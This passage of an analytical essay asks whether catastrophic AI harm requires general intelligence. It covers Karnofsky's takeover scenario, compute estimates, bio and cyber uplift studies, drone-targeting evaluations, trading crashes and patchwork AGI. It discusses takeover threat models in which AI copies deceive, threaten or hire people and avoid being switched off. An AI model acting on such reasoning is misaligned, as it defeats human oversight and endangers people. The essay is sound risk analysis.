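The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used for AI, was for xAI's Grok 4. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a two-thousandth of Karnofsky's 10³⁰. If each copy needs as much computing to run as he assumes, that amount would support about 160,000 copies for a year, instead of 300 million. But the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would follow in a little under five years.

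AI companies also have more chips than a single training run uses, so the calculation can be repeated for a whole company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI's earlier *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that 480,000 H100s can do about 10²⁵ FLOP of useful work a day, which is 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. Using Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each copy needs, one chip could run 2.4 copies, and all of OpenAI's chips could run about 4.2 million.

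Other estimates of the running cost give different answers:

| Estimate of what one human-equivalent worker needs | Workers running day and night on OpenAI's chips |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky: 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 4.2 million |
| A figure for the human brain: 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 420,000 |
| *Compute as People*: half an hour on an H100 for each hour of expert work | 3.5 million |
| Epoch AI: the amount of text GPT-5 produces, compared with human work | 8.5 million (0.5 million to 360 million) |

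*Compute as People* and Epoch AI both count only work that the models can already do. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and converted this into human workers in two ways. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day's work on software tasks that the testing organisation METR had timed with human programmers, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and reached a median of 7 million people working eight-hour days. The table adjusts that figure for work around the clock and for all of OpenAI's chips, including those used for research and training.

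The computing needed to run each AI worker is much more uncertain than the number of chips available. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the size of OpenAI's fleet is 1.25 million to 2.19 million chips, a range of less than a factor of two. Its interval for the number of workers, from 400,000 to 300 million, spans a factor of 750. Nobody knows how much computing a model would need to match a person across all remote work. If the first such systems had to reason at great length to do so, there might be few of them.

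Even 8.5 million workers would be about four times the staff of the largest employer, which has 2.1 million, but a tiny group beside the world's 5 billion people of working age. So if OpenAI's models had become fully human-level at the end of 2025, they would not have come close to outnumbering humanity. This could change quickly, because OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Three more years of that growth would turn 4.2 million copies into about 270 million, close to Karnofsky's original number. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That would equal the thinking time of 50 million people, but the forecast depends on large gains in efficiency.

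Fewer copies might still matter a great deal. *Counting AGIs* points out that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI, so a similar number of human-level AI workers could speed it up substantially. A few thousand AI researchers could not overpower anyone, but their work could lead to more capable AI.

One commentary on Karnofsky's scenario questions whether a company could usefully manage hundreds of millions of AI workers within a year or so, especially if their inventions needed factories, trials and regulatory approval. It also argues that he leaves out politics. Rival governments would probably see human-level AI as a military matter and might build fortified research sites with their own power supplies. Karnofsky expects the AIs to need a protected headquarters where people can't switch them off, and in this version a government would have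 built one for them. The commentary concludes that the scenario doesn't really depend on such large numbers. That seems right if people give the AIs protection and control of weapons, but then much of the AIs' power would come from that access, whereas the original argument relied on their numbers.

### Doubts about the power of intelligence

Karnofsky and Bostrom both assume that enough intelligence, in one mind or many, will overcome other advantages. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions this. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she thinks people owe their power mostly to accumulated knowledge and tools, but she also credits cooperation. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any person to match the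 achievements of a whole society.

This is a good reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman system could quickly take over. It is a weaker objection to Karnofsky's argument, because the AI copies he describes form a society. A reader's comment on *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, similarly argues that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and transfer its memories. Grace herself expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, but she is more doubtful that society will let them use these strengths. On this view, AI systems' access matters at least as much as their intelligence, because they may not gain much power from their work if they can't own property and the money they earn goes to their owners.

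Human institutions are a collective intelligence too. Grace restates the argument for AI risk with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and have interests that don't fully match everyone else's, yet few people expect one to exterminate humanity. Carlsmith replies that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them, which would not be true of a corporation with no people in it. Grace anticipates this reply and says that the argument for AI risk should then spell out the differences. One important difference is that employees can refuse an order, resign or call the police. To take over, a corporation would need the cooperation of thousands of people with lives outside it, whereas copies of one AI system might all go along with the plan.

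Grace also argues that cleverness brings people surprisingly little power. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule over them. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a related criticism of Bostrom by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom had stressed that a fairly small increase in brain size gave people a great deal of power. Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared brought no such gain, so a superintelligent computer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

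The usual reply is that people are so similar in intelligence that comparing them tells us little. Grace thinks chess is evidence against this. The best human players are about 2,000 rating points above the worst, while amateurs are perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above a program that moves at random. A better reply is that IQ is the wrong measure. Carlsmith's first condition concerns tasks that bring power, such as persuasion and political strategy, and Mensa doesn't select people for skill at those. But anyone who gives this reply can't also treat progress on academic tests as evidence that AI is becoming powerful.

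Some people define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many domains, which makes its link with power true by definition. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, observes that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If "general intelligence" includes everything that made Stalin powerful, a takeover obviously requires it, but the claim that danger requires general intelligence no longer helps identify which AI systems to worry about.

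AI may also have less room to improve on human performance than people suppose. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a competent child, and AI may never predict the weather much further ahead than people can. Grace guesses that there is plenty of room in most of the areas that matter, and she accepts that even a small lead can decide a contest. She also expects the defenders to have AI tools. But Karnofsky's scenario is most dangerous when the AI systems that people rely on for defence coordinate with the attackers.

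Physical production is a further obstacle. Grace expects science to move very fast where thinking is the bottleneck, but not in fields such as medicine. Concrete takes time to set and clinical trials take time to run, however many copies of a system there are. Karnofsky replies that the copies could use equipment people have already built and recruit people to do physical work. He expects companies and armies to put AI in charge of large numbers of robots, drones and weapons, because this is profitable or useful. His reply depends on them doing so. With few robots and no AI-controlled weapons, the copies would have to build up their strength slowly, and people would have more time to notice.

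The total amount of AI thinking therefore matters, as Grace says in another of her objections. She thinks AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. The estimates for OpenAI's chips are far below a million civilisations, and Grace gives no threshold between her two cases.

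In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply to Grace point by point. They contend that existing work already addresses her objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Karnofsky's scenario avoids some of her objections by replacing one superhuman mind with many ordinary ones, but those about rights, property and production still apply because they concern access. Grace herself considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

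### Whether one missing skill would block a takeover

Today's models are far from the even, human-level ability that Karnofsky assumes. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for March was 23%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. More than half of their recent successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. Success rates therefore vary threefold between two kinds of work even within AI research, the field behind Bostrom's first superpower.

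Uneven skills do the most harm to long plans. If a plan has ten steps and a system has a 79% chance of completing each, the whole plan works about 9% of the time. At 46% it works about once in 2,400 attempts, and at 25% about once in a million. If the system could try each step three times and the attempts were independent, a 46% chance at each step would rise to 84%, and the whole plan would work about 18% of the time. An ordinary software project allows such retries, but a secret plan may not, because a failed attempt to steal money or copy files could reveal it.

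These calculations only illustrate how errors add up, since OpenAI's staff did not choose the tasks to resemble steps in a takeover. Agents can also be very good at something that would matter in a takeover, as when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled in seven months, so it would be unwise to rely for long on any particular weakness.

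Some weaknesses would not stop a system even if they lasted. An AI that can't handle laboratory equipment, sign a lease or walk into a bank could pay someone who can. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could also win human help through deception, threats, or genuine promises of good treatment after a takeover. He expects that they could rent property and servers through these helpers. If so, money and persuasion can replace many other skills. But any helper might talk to the police, and a large conspiracy is much harder to hide than a small one. A system that hires people to cover many gaps therefore depends more on its ability to deceive and to judge whom to trust.

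Other skills are much harder to buy. A system can hire an engineer without explaining the project's purpose, but it can't easily get advice on taking over without revealing its plan. It has to recognise which skills it lacks, keep the plan secret, and notice when people have become suspicious. These abilities are close to Carlsmith's strategic awareness, and they require a broad understanding of people and institutions. A system could have that understanding and still fall well short of AGI. Without it, the system could take over only if a willing human partner supplied the strategy. The plan would then be the human's, and the AI might need to be good at only one thing.

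## What narrow systems can do when people or institutions supply the rest

A narrow system doesn't understand the world well enough to plan a takeover against people who resist it, but it might still cause a catastrophe if somebody else provided what it lacked. A person who already wanted to do great harm could supply the goal, the plan and the materials, and use the system for one skill that few people have. Or an institution could put a simple program in charge of something so important that a mistake would cause a catastrophe, even though nobody wanted any harm. The danger in the first case depends on how much of the skill the AI provides, and in the second on whether people can stop the program in time.

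### The case for worrying about narrow systems first

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, published in May 2026 by the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that the first large-scale harms will probably come before AGI. Because AI progress has been uneven, a system that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in every other should arrive before one that is good at everything. A malicious expert would need only a model with strong biological abilities to develop a new weapon, and large cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. The article compares such a narrow system to a gun in the hands of a toddler. It also warns that people who think AGI is far off or badly defined may ignore risks that don't depend on it, though it accepts that loss of control does depend on AGI.

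The argument from uneven progress is reasonable, but the article offers little evidence that a narrow system could already do damage on this scale. The toddler comparison also leaves out the people who made the gun, loaded it and left it within reach.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong described a narrow AI that could kill people even if its owner was not malicious. In his thought experiment, which he credits partly to the philosopher Toby Ord, a superhuman drug-designing system contains detailed knowledge of biology and epidemiology but none of people's wishes. Its makers ask it to reduce the number of deaths 50 years from now. Fewer people would die that year if far fewer were alive, so the system designs a drug that passes its safety trials and then kills or sterilises patients years later.

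Some of Armstrong's readers objected that a system with no model of human minds couldn't lie, so its operators could ask what the drug would do. Armstrong answered that it wouldn't need to lie. It might print a design and a list of predicted benefits, and nobody would realise that the low death rate came from a shrunken population. Another reader thought a system able to reason about the whole population was less narrow than Armstrong supposed.

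The story also requires many people to help the system unknowingly. A company has to make the drug, regulators have to approve it, and doctors have to prescribe it to a large part of humanity before anyone sees the delayed effect. That makes the scenario unlikely, but it shows how a narrow system could do enormous harm if enough people acted on its output. Armstrong thought a general system would be more threatening because it could plan for human countermeasures. He suggested that the most dangerous AI might combine minimal general intelligence with an overwhelming advantage in one field.

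### Specialised models in biology and chemistry

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that software a small American drug-discovery company used to design medicines could also design poisons. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The software was narrow, since it could only propose molecules and score them. But the researchers didn't make any of the molecules, and VX had been known for decades. The study therefore covered only the design of a poison, which is one part of what a chemical attack would require.

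Specialised models have since produced designs that work in the laboratory. Evo 2 is a genomic language model, which learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026), an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, reports that it trained on roughly 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. Researchers at the Arc Institute had it design new viruses that infect bacteria, starting from one that cannot infect people. They built the most promising designs and saw new virus particles multiply. Igiogbe distinguishes between producing a design that works and understanding why it works. A system could be dangerous without that understanding. But the model did only one step of this long project, and trained biologists chose the goal, selected the designs and did all the laboratory work.

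According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 tried to limit misuse by leaving viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. The review warns that fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on a smaller set of chosen data, may restore abilities that developers have tried to restrict. Researchers had hardly studied this risk in biological models when *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) proposed a set of tests for it. The review also cites an analysis that found no correlation between how useful a biological tool would be for misuse and how easy it is to obtain.

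Removing the dangerous skill while keeping the useful one would be difficult. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used such models to predict which variants of the virus would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

### How much AI helps beginners

A specialised biological model is most useful to somebody who can already work in a laboratory. The more common fear is that a chatbot will supply the missing expertise to somebody who can't. The experiments below test whether AI well short of AGI can provide one scarce skill to a person who has the rest. They can't show what a narrow system would do, because chatbots are not narrow systems.

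AI greatly helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave difficult biology questions and design problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved problems. Participants with access to several leading models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had scores from experts working without AI for four of the eight sets of tasks, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four. This comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that people didn't know how to use them well or when to trust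 them.

In a laboratory, most of this advantage disappeared. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. They could use a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, but had no teacher. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models of the time, with the safety filters switched off. The main test was to complete three tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers use to carry genes, and it causes no known disease. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

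With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. After the trial, they combined the results from all five tasks that participants had attempted and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

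Subject experts and skilled forecasters surveyed before the results were known had expected much higher completion rates. They predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the three tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### Whether hands-on skill is the bottleneck

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that much of the participants' trouble started before they began hands-on work. Researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before this analysis, some people took the trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. If so, better chatbots might make little difference.

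One task required participants to choose the right materials and method before starting the manual work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, and the models had frequently given them wrong advice. Only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 41%. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable approach and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That may be too optimistic, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful with the manual work.

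Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, but newer models are still unreliable at planning a whole experiment. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a set of tests on joining pieces of DNA, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required a full laboratory protocol. Its failures often came from omitting checks that an experienced biologist would routinely make, and rarely from gaps in basic knowledge. Given ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 of 50, but this would help a novice only if they could recognise which attempt was right.

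SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also question how long it takes to learn the manual skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they estimate that people can learn basic techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to follow a complete procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that someone seeking to do harm might need only the basic skills. Hong's participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work, so their low success rate is compatible with these estimates and doesn't show how they would have done after a year.

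Getting materials is a separate obstacle. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and everything in it, and caution that their results don't show whether participants could have set up a laboratory or carried out a complete project on their own. An attacker would have to do both without arousing suspicion. The objection is therefore strong when applied to a lone beginner with a chatbot, but much weaker for a trained biologist, who has the manual skill, may have legitimate access to a laboratory, and can tell good advice from bad.

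Forecasters seem to agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. That fivefold benefit is nearly double the top of Hong's range. The forecasters thus expected the danger to grow much less than the skill, which is what we would expect if skill is only one member of a minimal sufficient set and the others are still hard to obtain.

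### Cyberattacks

Hacking is done entirely in software and doesn't require a laboratory, so an AI agent can do the work itself instead of giving instructions to a person.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers took software that security professionals had built to test defences and ran it with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found that this made their attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The tools did nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, though future versions may not be. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly every attack the agency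 had seen.

Many organisations have survived with poor security because nobody had the time to find their mistakes. Attackers can now find and exploit these long-tolerated weaknesses on a large scale. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents for this reason (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). In this case the victims supply part of what the AI needs by leaving their systems open.

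The best models can do considerably more than these attackers have done so far. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that the testers had not planted any flaw for the models to find. The NCSC called the result a significant step up in capability. It has also warned that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, NCSC, 2026).

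These attacks use general-purpose language models, so they are better evidence that hacking doesn't require AGI than that a narrow system can do it. But a destructive program may need very little intelligence. In 2017 NotPetya, a malicious program that contained no AI, spread by itself through the networks of companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion, ten times California's threshold for a catastrophe. NotPetya's makers, whom the United States and Britain identified as Russian military intelligence, did all the planning, and the victims' shared software and poor defences made much of the damage possible.

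### Finding people and guiding drones

Research on misuse has focused mostly on biology and hacking, but most armed conflict uses more ordinary means. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested two skills that used to require scarce specialists: identifying and locating people, and writing the software that guides a drone.

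In one test, models had to say where a photograph was taken from the image alone. Across 6,000 photographs, Claude Mythos Preview had a typical error of 37 kilometres. The typical error is 151 kilometres for the best human players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street scenes, and 1,714 kilometres for players in a mid-level division. The comparison is rough because the model and the players saw different pictures, though the players had the advantage of being able to look around.

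A model's speed may matter more than its accuracy. In another test, models searched invented social media posts for accounts that belonged to the same person. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic points out that the data needed to track people is often already available, so much of their protection comes from the cost of analysts' time.

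For the drone tests, models wrote flight software, tried it in a simulator, and revised it after each of a fixed number of flights. In the main test, a drone had to reach a vehicle that somebody had marked in the first frame of its camera's video. The table shows the share of simulated launches that hit:

| Model | Parked, easily visible vehicle | Vehicle moving at road speed | All nine settings |
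|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open model from China) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. The models' ranking also changed from skill to skill, which an overall score for general ability would not have shown. Opus 5 led the drone tests, but its typical error in the photograph test was 181 kilometres, nearly five times that of Mythos Preview.

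Anthropic regards the results as a lower bound, because the models worked without the internet or a human partner. But it acknowledges that simulation is no substitute for tests with real hardware, and that it didn't measure how much the models would help an actual group. It also expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. This constraint limits mass killing more than individual murder, because copying guidance software costs almost nothing, but killing thousands of people would still take a great many drones and explosives. Armies already have these, so the software would help those who are already well armed the most.

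### Whether people are the real danger

In all these cases of misuse, a person decides to do harm. Someone could fairly object that the danger comes from people, and that AI is the latest of many tools they have used. NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), gives this objection some support. It judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they pursue it.

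The objection affects which safeguards would help. If an AI system had no goals and merely answered a poisoner's questions, making its goals safer would not help. Controls on dangerous materials, ordinary policing and limits on who may use the model would help more. But the objection doesn't justify leaving specialised systems alone. If a person could not have carried out an attack without the system, the system was a necessary part of it, whoever had the idea. If the person could have managed just as well without it, as with a poison whose formula is in textbooks, AI added little. The evidence so far includes more examples of AI making known kinds of harm quicker and cheaper than of AI making new kinds possible.

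A stronger version of the objection is that general intelligence is still present in these cases, because the human partner has it. One of Armstrong's readers similarly argued that a purely narrow AI stops being narrow once it is combined with a person. On this view, the original claim is true of the person and machine together, though not of the machine alone. This is a fair description of misuse, but it fails for accidents, in which people give a simple program access and no person or machine plans any harm.

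### Two failures in the stock market

Stock trading offers good examples because firms let simple programs trade very large sums very quickly. Neither of the following programs was intelligent in any ordinary sense.

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to an order issued by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2013, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, and a technician forgot one of them. That server still contained a function the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new system used the same signal that had once switched it on. The old function no longer tracked whether a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the exchanges. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders.

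The program had a direct link to the exchanges and could, in practice, use all of the firm's capital. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block a trade. It was like a spending rule that exists only in an AI bookkeeper's instructions. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those malfunction too. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute until staff shut the system down, and Knight survived only because other firms put in $400 million within days.

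The second case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report, two US regulators traced it to an investment company that wanted to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the stock market. Its program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the trading in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly back and forth among themselves. This extra trading made the selling program sell faster. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

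The futures fell more than 5% in under five minutes. At the lowest point, the whole market had lost almost $1 trillion in value, and a few shares had sold for a penny. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, long enough for buyers to return, and prices began to rise. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The cause is still disputed. Some researchers think the report put too much weight on the single large sale, and US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, saying his fake orders had contributed to the crash.

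These cases complicate Transformer's concession that loss of control needs AGI. Knight's staff could not direct or correct their own program for 45 minutes, and their first attempt made matters worse. That fits a broad definition of loss of control, although the harm was small enough to count as a deviation on Apollo's scale. The concession is much more convincing for a takeover, in which the system has to keep people from regaining control. Knight's program did nothing to prevent its owners from switching it off, but they took too long to work out how.

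### What would make such a failure catastrophic

At Knight's average rate of loss, the total would have passed California's threshold of $1 billion after about an hour and forty minutes, if the firm's money had lasted that long. But much of the $460 million Knight lost went to other traders, so the world as a whole was not poorer by that amount. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the flash crash, and investors could refinance a firm. A similar error would be a catastrophe only if it did physical damage that nobody could reverse, reached far beyond the firm that made it, and did so faster than people or independent safeguards could respond. A program that controls an electricity grid or a chemical plant could do irreversible physical damage. Whether the damage spread that far and that fast would depend on the machinery around the program and hardly at all on its intelligence.

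The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote an essay, which he called very speculative, on risks from narrow AI that does not act as an agent. In one scenario, society comes to rely on a few services, such as the internet or the grid, and hands each one to a single AI system, so that one bug could cause havoc. Ngo thought this problem was predictable enough for normal mechanisms to handle, especially since people already distrust AI. One reader replied that the flash crash suggested financial systems were more fragile than he assumed. Ngo was more worried that narrow AI would help a small elite hold power indefinitely, make war between great powers more likely, or make destructive technology easier to misuse.

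The history of trading gives some support to each of them. After 2010 regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares, and no later failure has destroyed the market. But a rule adopted in 2010 required firms like Knight to have controls that would block orders beyond preset limits, and Knight still lacked effective ones. Normal mechanisms also tend to improve after something goes wrong, which is acceptable when the first failure costs a few hundred million dollars but is a poor way to learn about systems whose first serious failure could kill millions of people.

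Nuclear warning and command is the clearest example of such a system. A missile launched from the other side of the world arrives in about 30 minutes, less time than Knight needed to stop its trading program. In 1979 an American command centre received signs of a large Soviet attack because somebody had fed data from a training exercise into the live system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms. Each time, people checked other sensors and found no missiles. The warning programs could raise an alarm but could not launch a weapon. If they had been linked directly to the weapons, a simple fault could have started a nuclear war.

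Having a person oversee an automated system helps only if that person has the time and confidence to disagree with it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries misidentified two friendly aircraft as threats and shot them down, killing three airmen. A US Defense Department advisory board later found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out letting an AI system launch them by itself, but a commander who believed a false warning could still order a launch.

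In September 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The software had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as the flare of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. That conclusion required some understanding of war and of how governments behave. The satellite system was dangerous in this case because it had no such general understanding, and Petrov prevented the harm by using his.

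## When many limited systems work together

An AI system can get what it lacks from other AI systems as well as from people. A bookkeeping agent that can't interpret a contract could ask an agent that can, and if it has no access to the bank, it could send its payment list to an agent that does. If enough systems worked together this way, the group might have the abilities and access needed to cause a catastrophe, even if no single system came close to having them.

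### General intelligence as a collection of services

Early writing about superintelligence mostly imagined a single agent with goals of its own. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an alternative called *Comprehensive AI Services* (CAIS). Each AI system would perform a task, such as translating text, designing a machine part or developing new AI systems. A collection that could produce a competent new service whenever somebody needed one would eventually cover every task, and so would have general intelligence even if none of its parts did. In workshop slides titled *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that comprehensiveness plays the same role in CAIS as generality does in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

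Drexler thought that combining many limited systems would be safer than building one general agent, because most useful tasks have natural limits. A translation system, however intelligent, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, so it would gain nothing by acquiring more computers or stopping people from switching it off. The incentives acting on the individual systems might still lead the collection to preserve itself and draw in resources. Drexler called these tendencies *tropisms*, like a plant's growth towards light, and argued that they don't turn the collection into a single agent with a will.

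He did warn in his report that AI services could strengthen bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also imagined a system that learns to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts and has access to the internet and other AI services. Such a system might bet on a fall in prices and then crash a power grid to cause one. If another service could do the hacking, the system itself would need only a very narrow goal and a way to place orders.

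Four years later, Drexler reviewed his predictions in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. Developers now usually adapt a general model to a role with instructions, tools and further training. Many of today's "limited" agents could therefore do far more than their jobs require, and their main limits are their instructions and access. Drexler also concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

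### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) develops a similar idea for networks of AI agents. Its *patchwork AGI* hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of it. In the paper's example of a financial report, an orchestrating agent asks one agent to find market news and company filings, another to extract the revenue and income figures, and a third to write and run code that analyses the trends. The orchestrator then combines the results. The group can analyse a company's finances, although no member could do it alone.

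Tomašev and colleagues expect such groups to form mainly because they save money. The best general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Developers also surround a model with software that guides it through a particular kind of work, which can make it worse at other kinds. Agents then have more reason to specialise and to buy in the skills they lack.

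Agents can combine their skills only if they can find and understand one another. Shared communication protocols make this easier. For example, the Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent connects them to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. If connecting an agent remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and a patchwork AGI will take longer to appear. If the cost falls almost to zero, the network could become very complex before anyone has built safeguards for it. The change could also be sudden, because a better orchestrator might get far more out of existing agents.

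People could fill some of the gaps. Tomašev and colleagues concede that allowing this could make the idea of a patchwork AGI trivial, since almost any AI system becomes general if a person does the hard parts. They would still count a group of agents as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work while people did only narrow jobs, such as those that require a body. This reverses the usual pattern of misuse, in which a person supplies the goal and the plan and AI supplies a skill.

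A patchwork AGI could appear without anyone noticing, because no single system would suddenly start passing harder tests. The main sign Tomašev and colleagues propose is a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. To catch this early, they suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how often new partnerships produce new kinds of ability, and watching for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily with each other.

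The hypothesis is a forecast without experimental evidence. It relied partly on the weakness of individual agents, most of which in 2025 could not reliably finish software tasks that took people three hours. Single models have improved a great deal since then, so one may become general before any network does. But two agents running on the same highly capable model can still have different passwords and tools, so working together would give them more access even if their abilities were identical.

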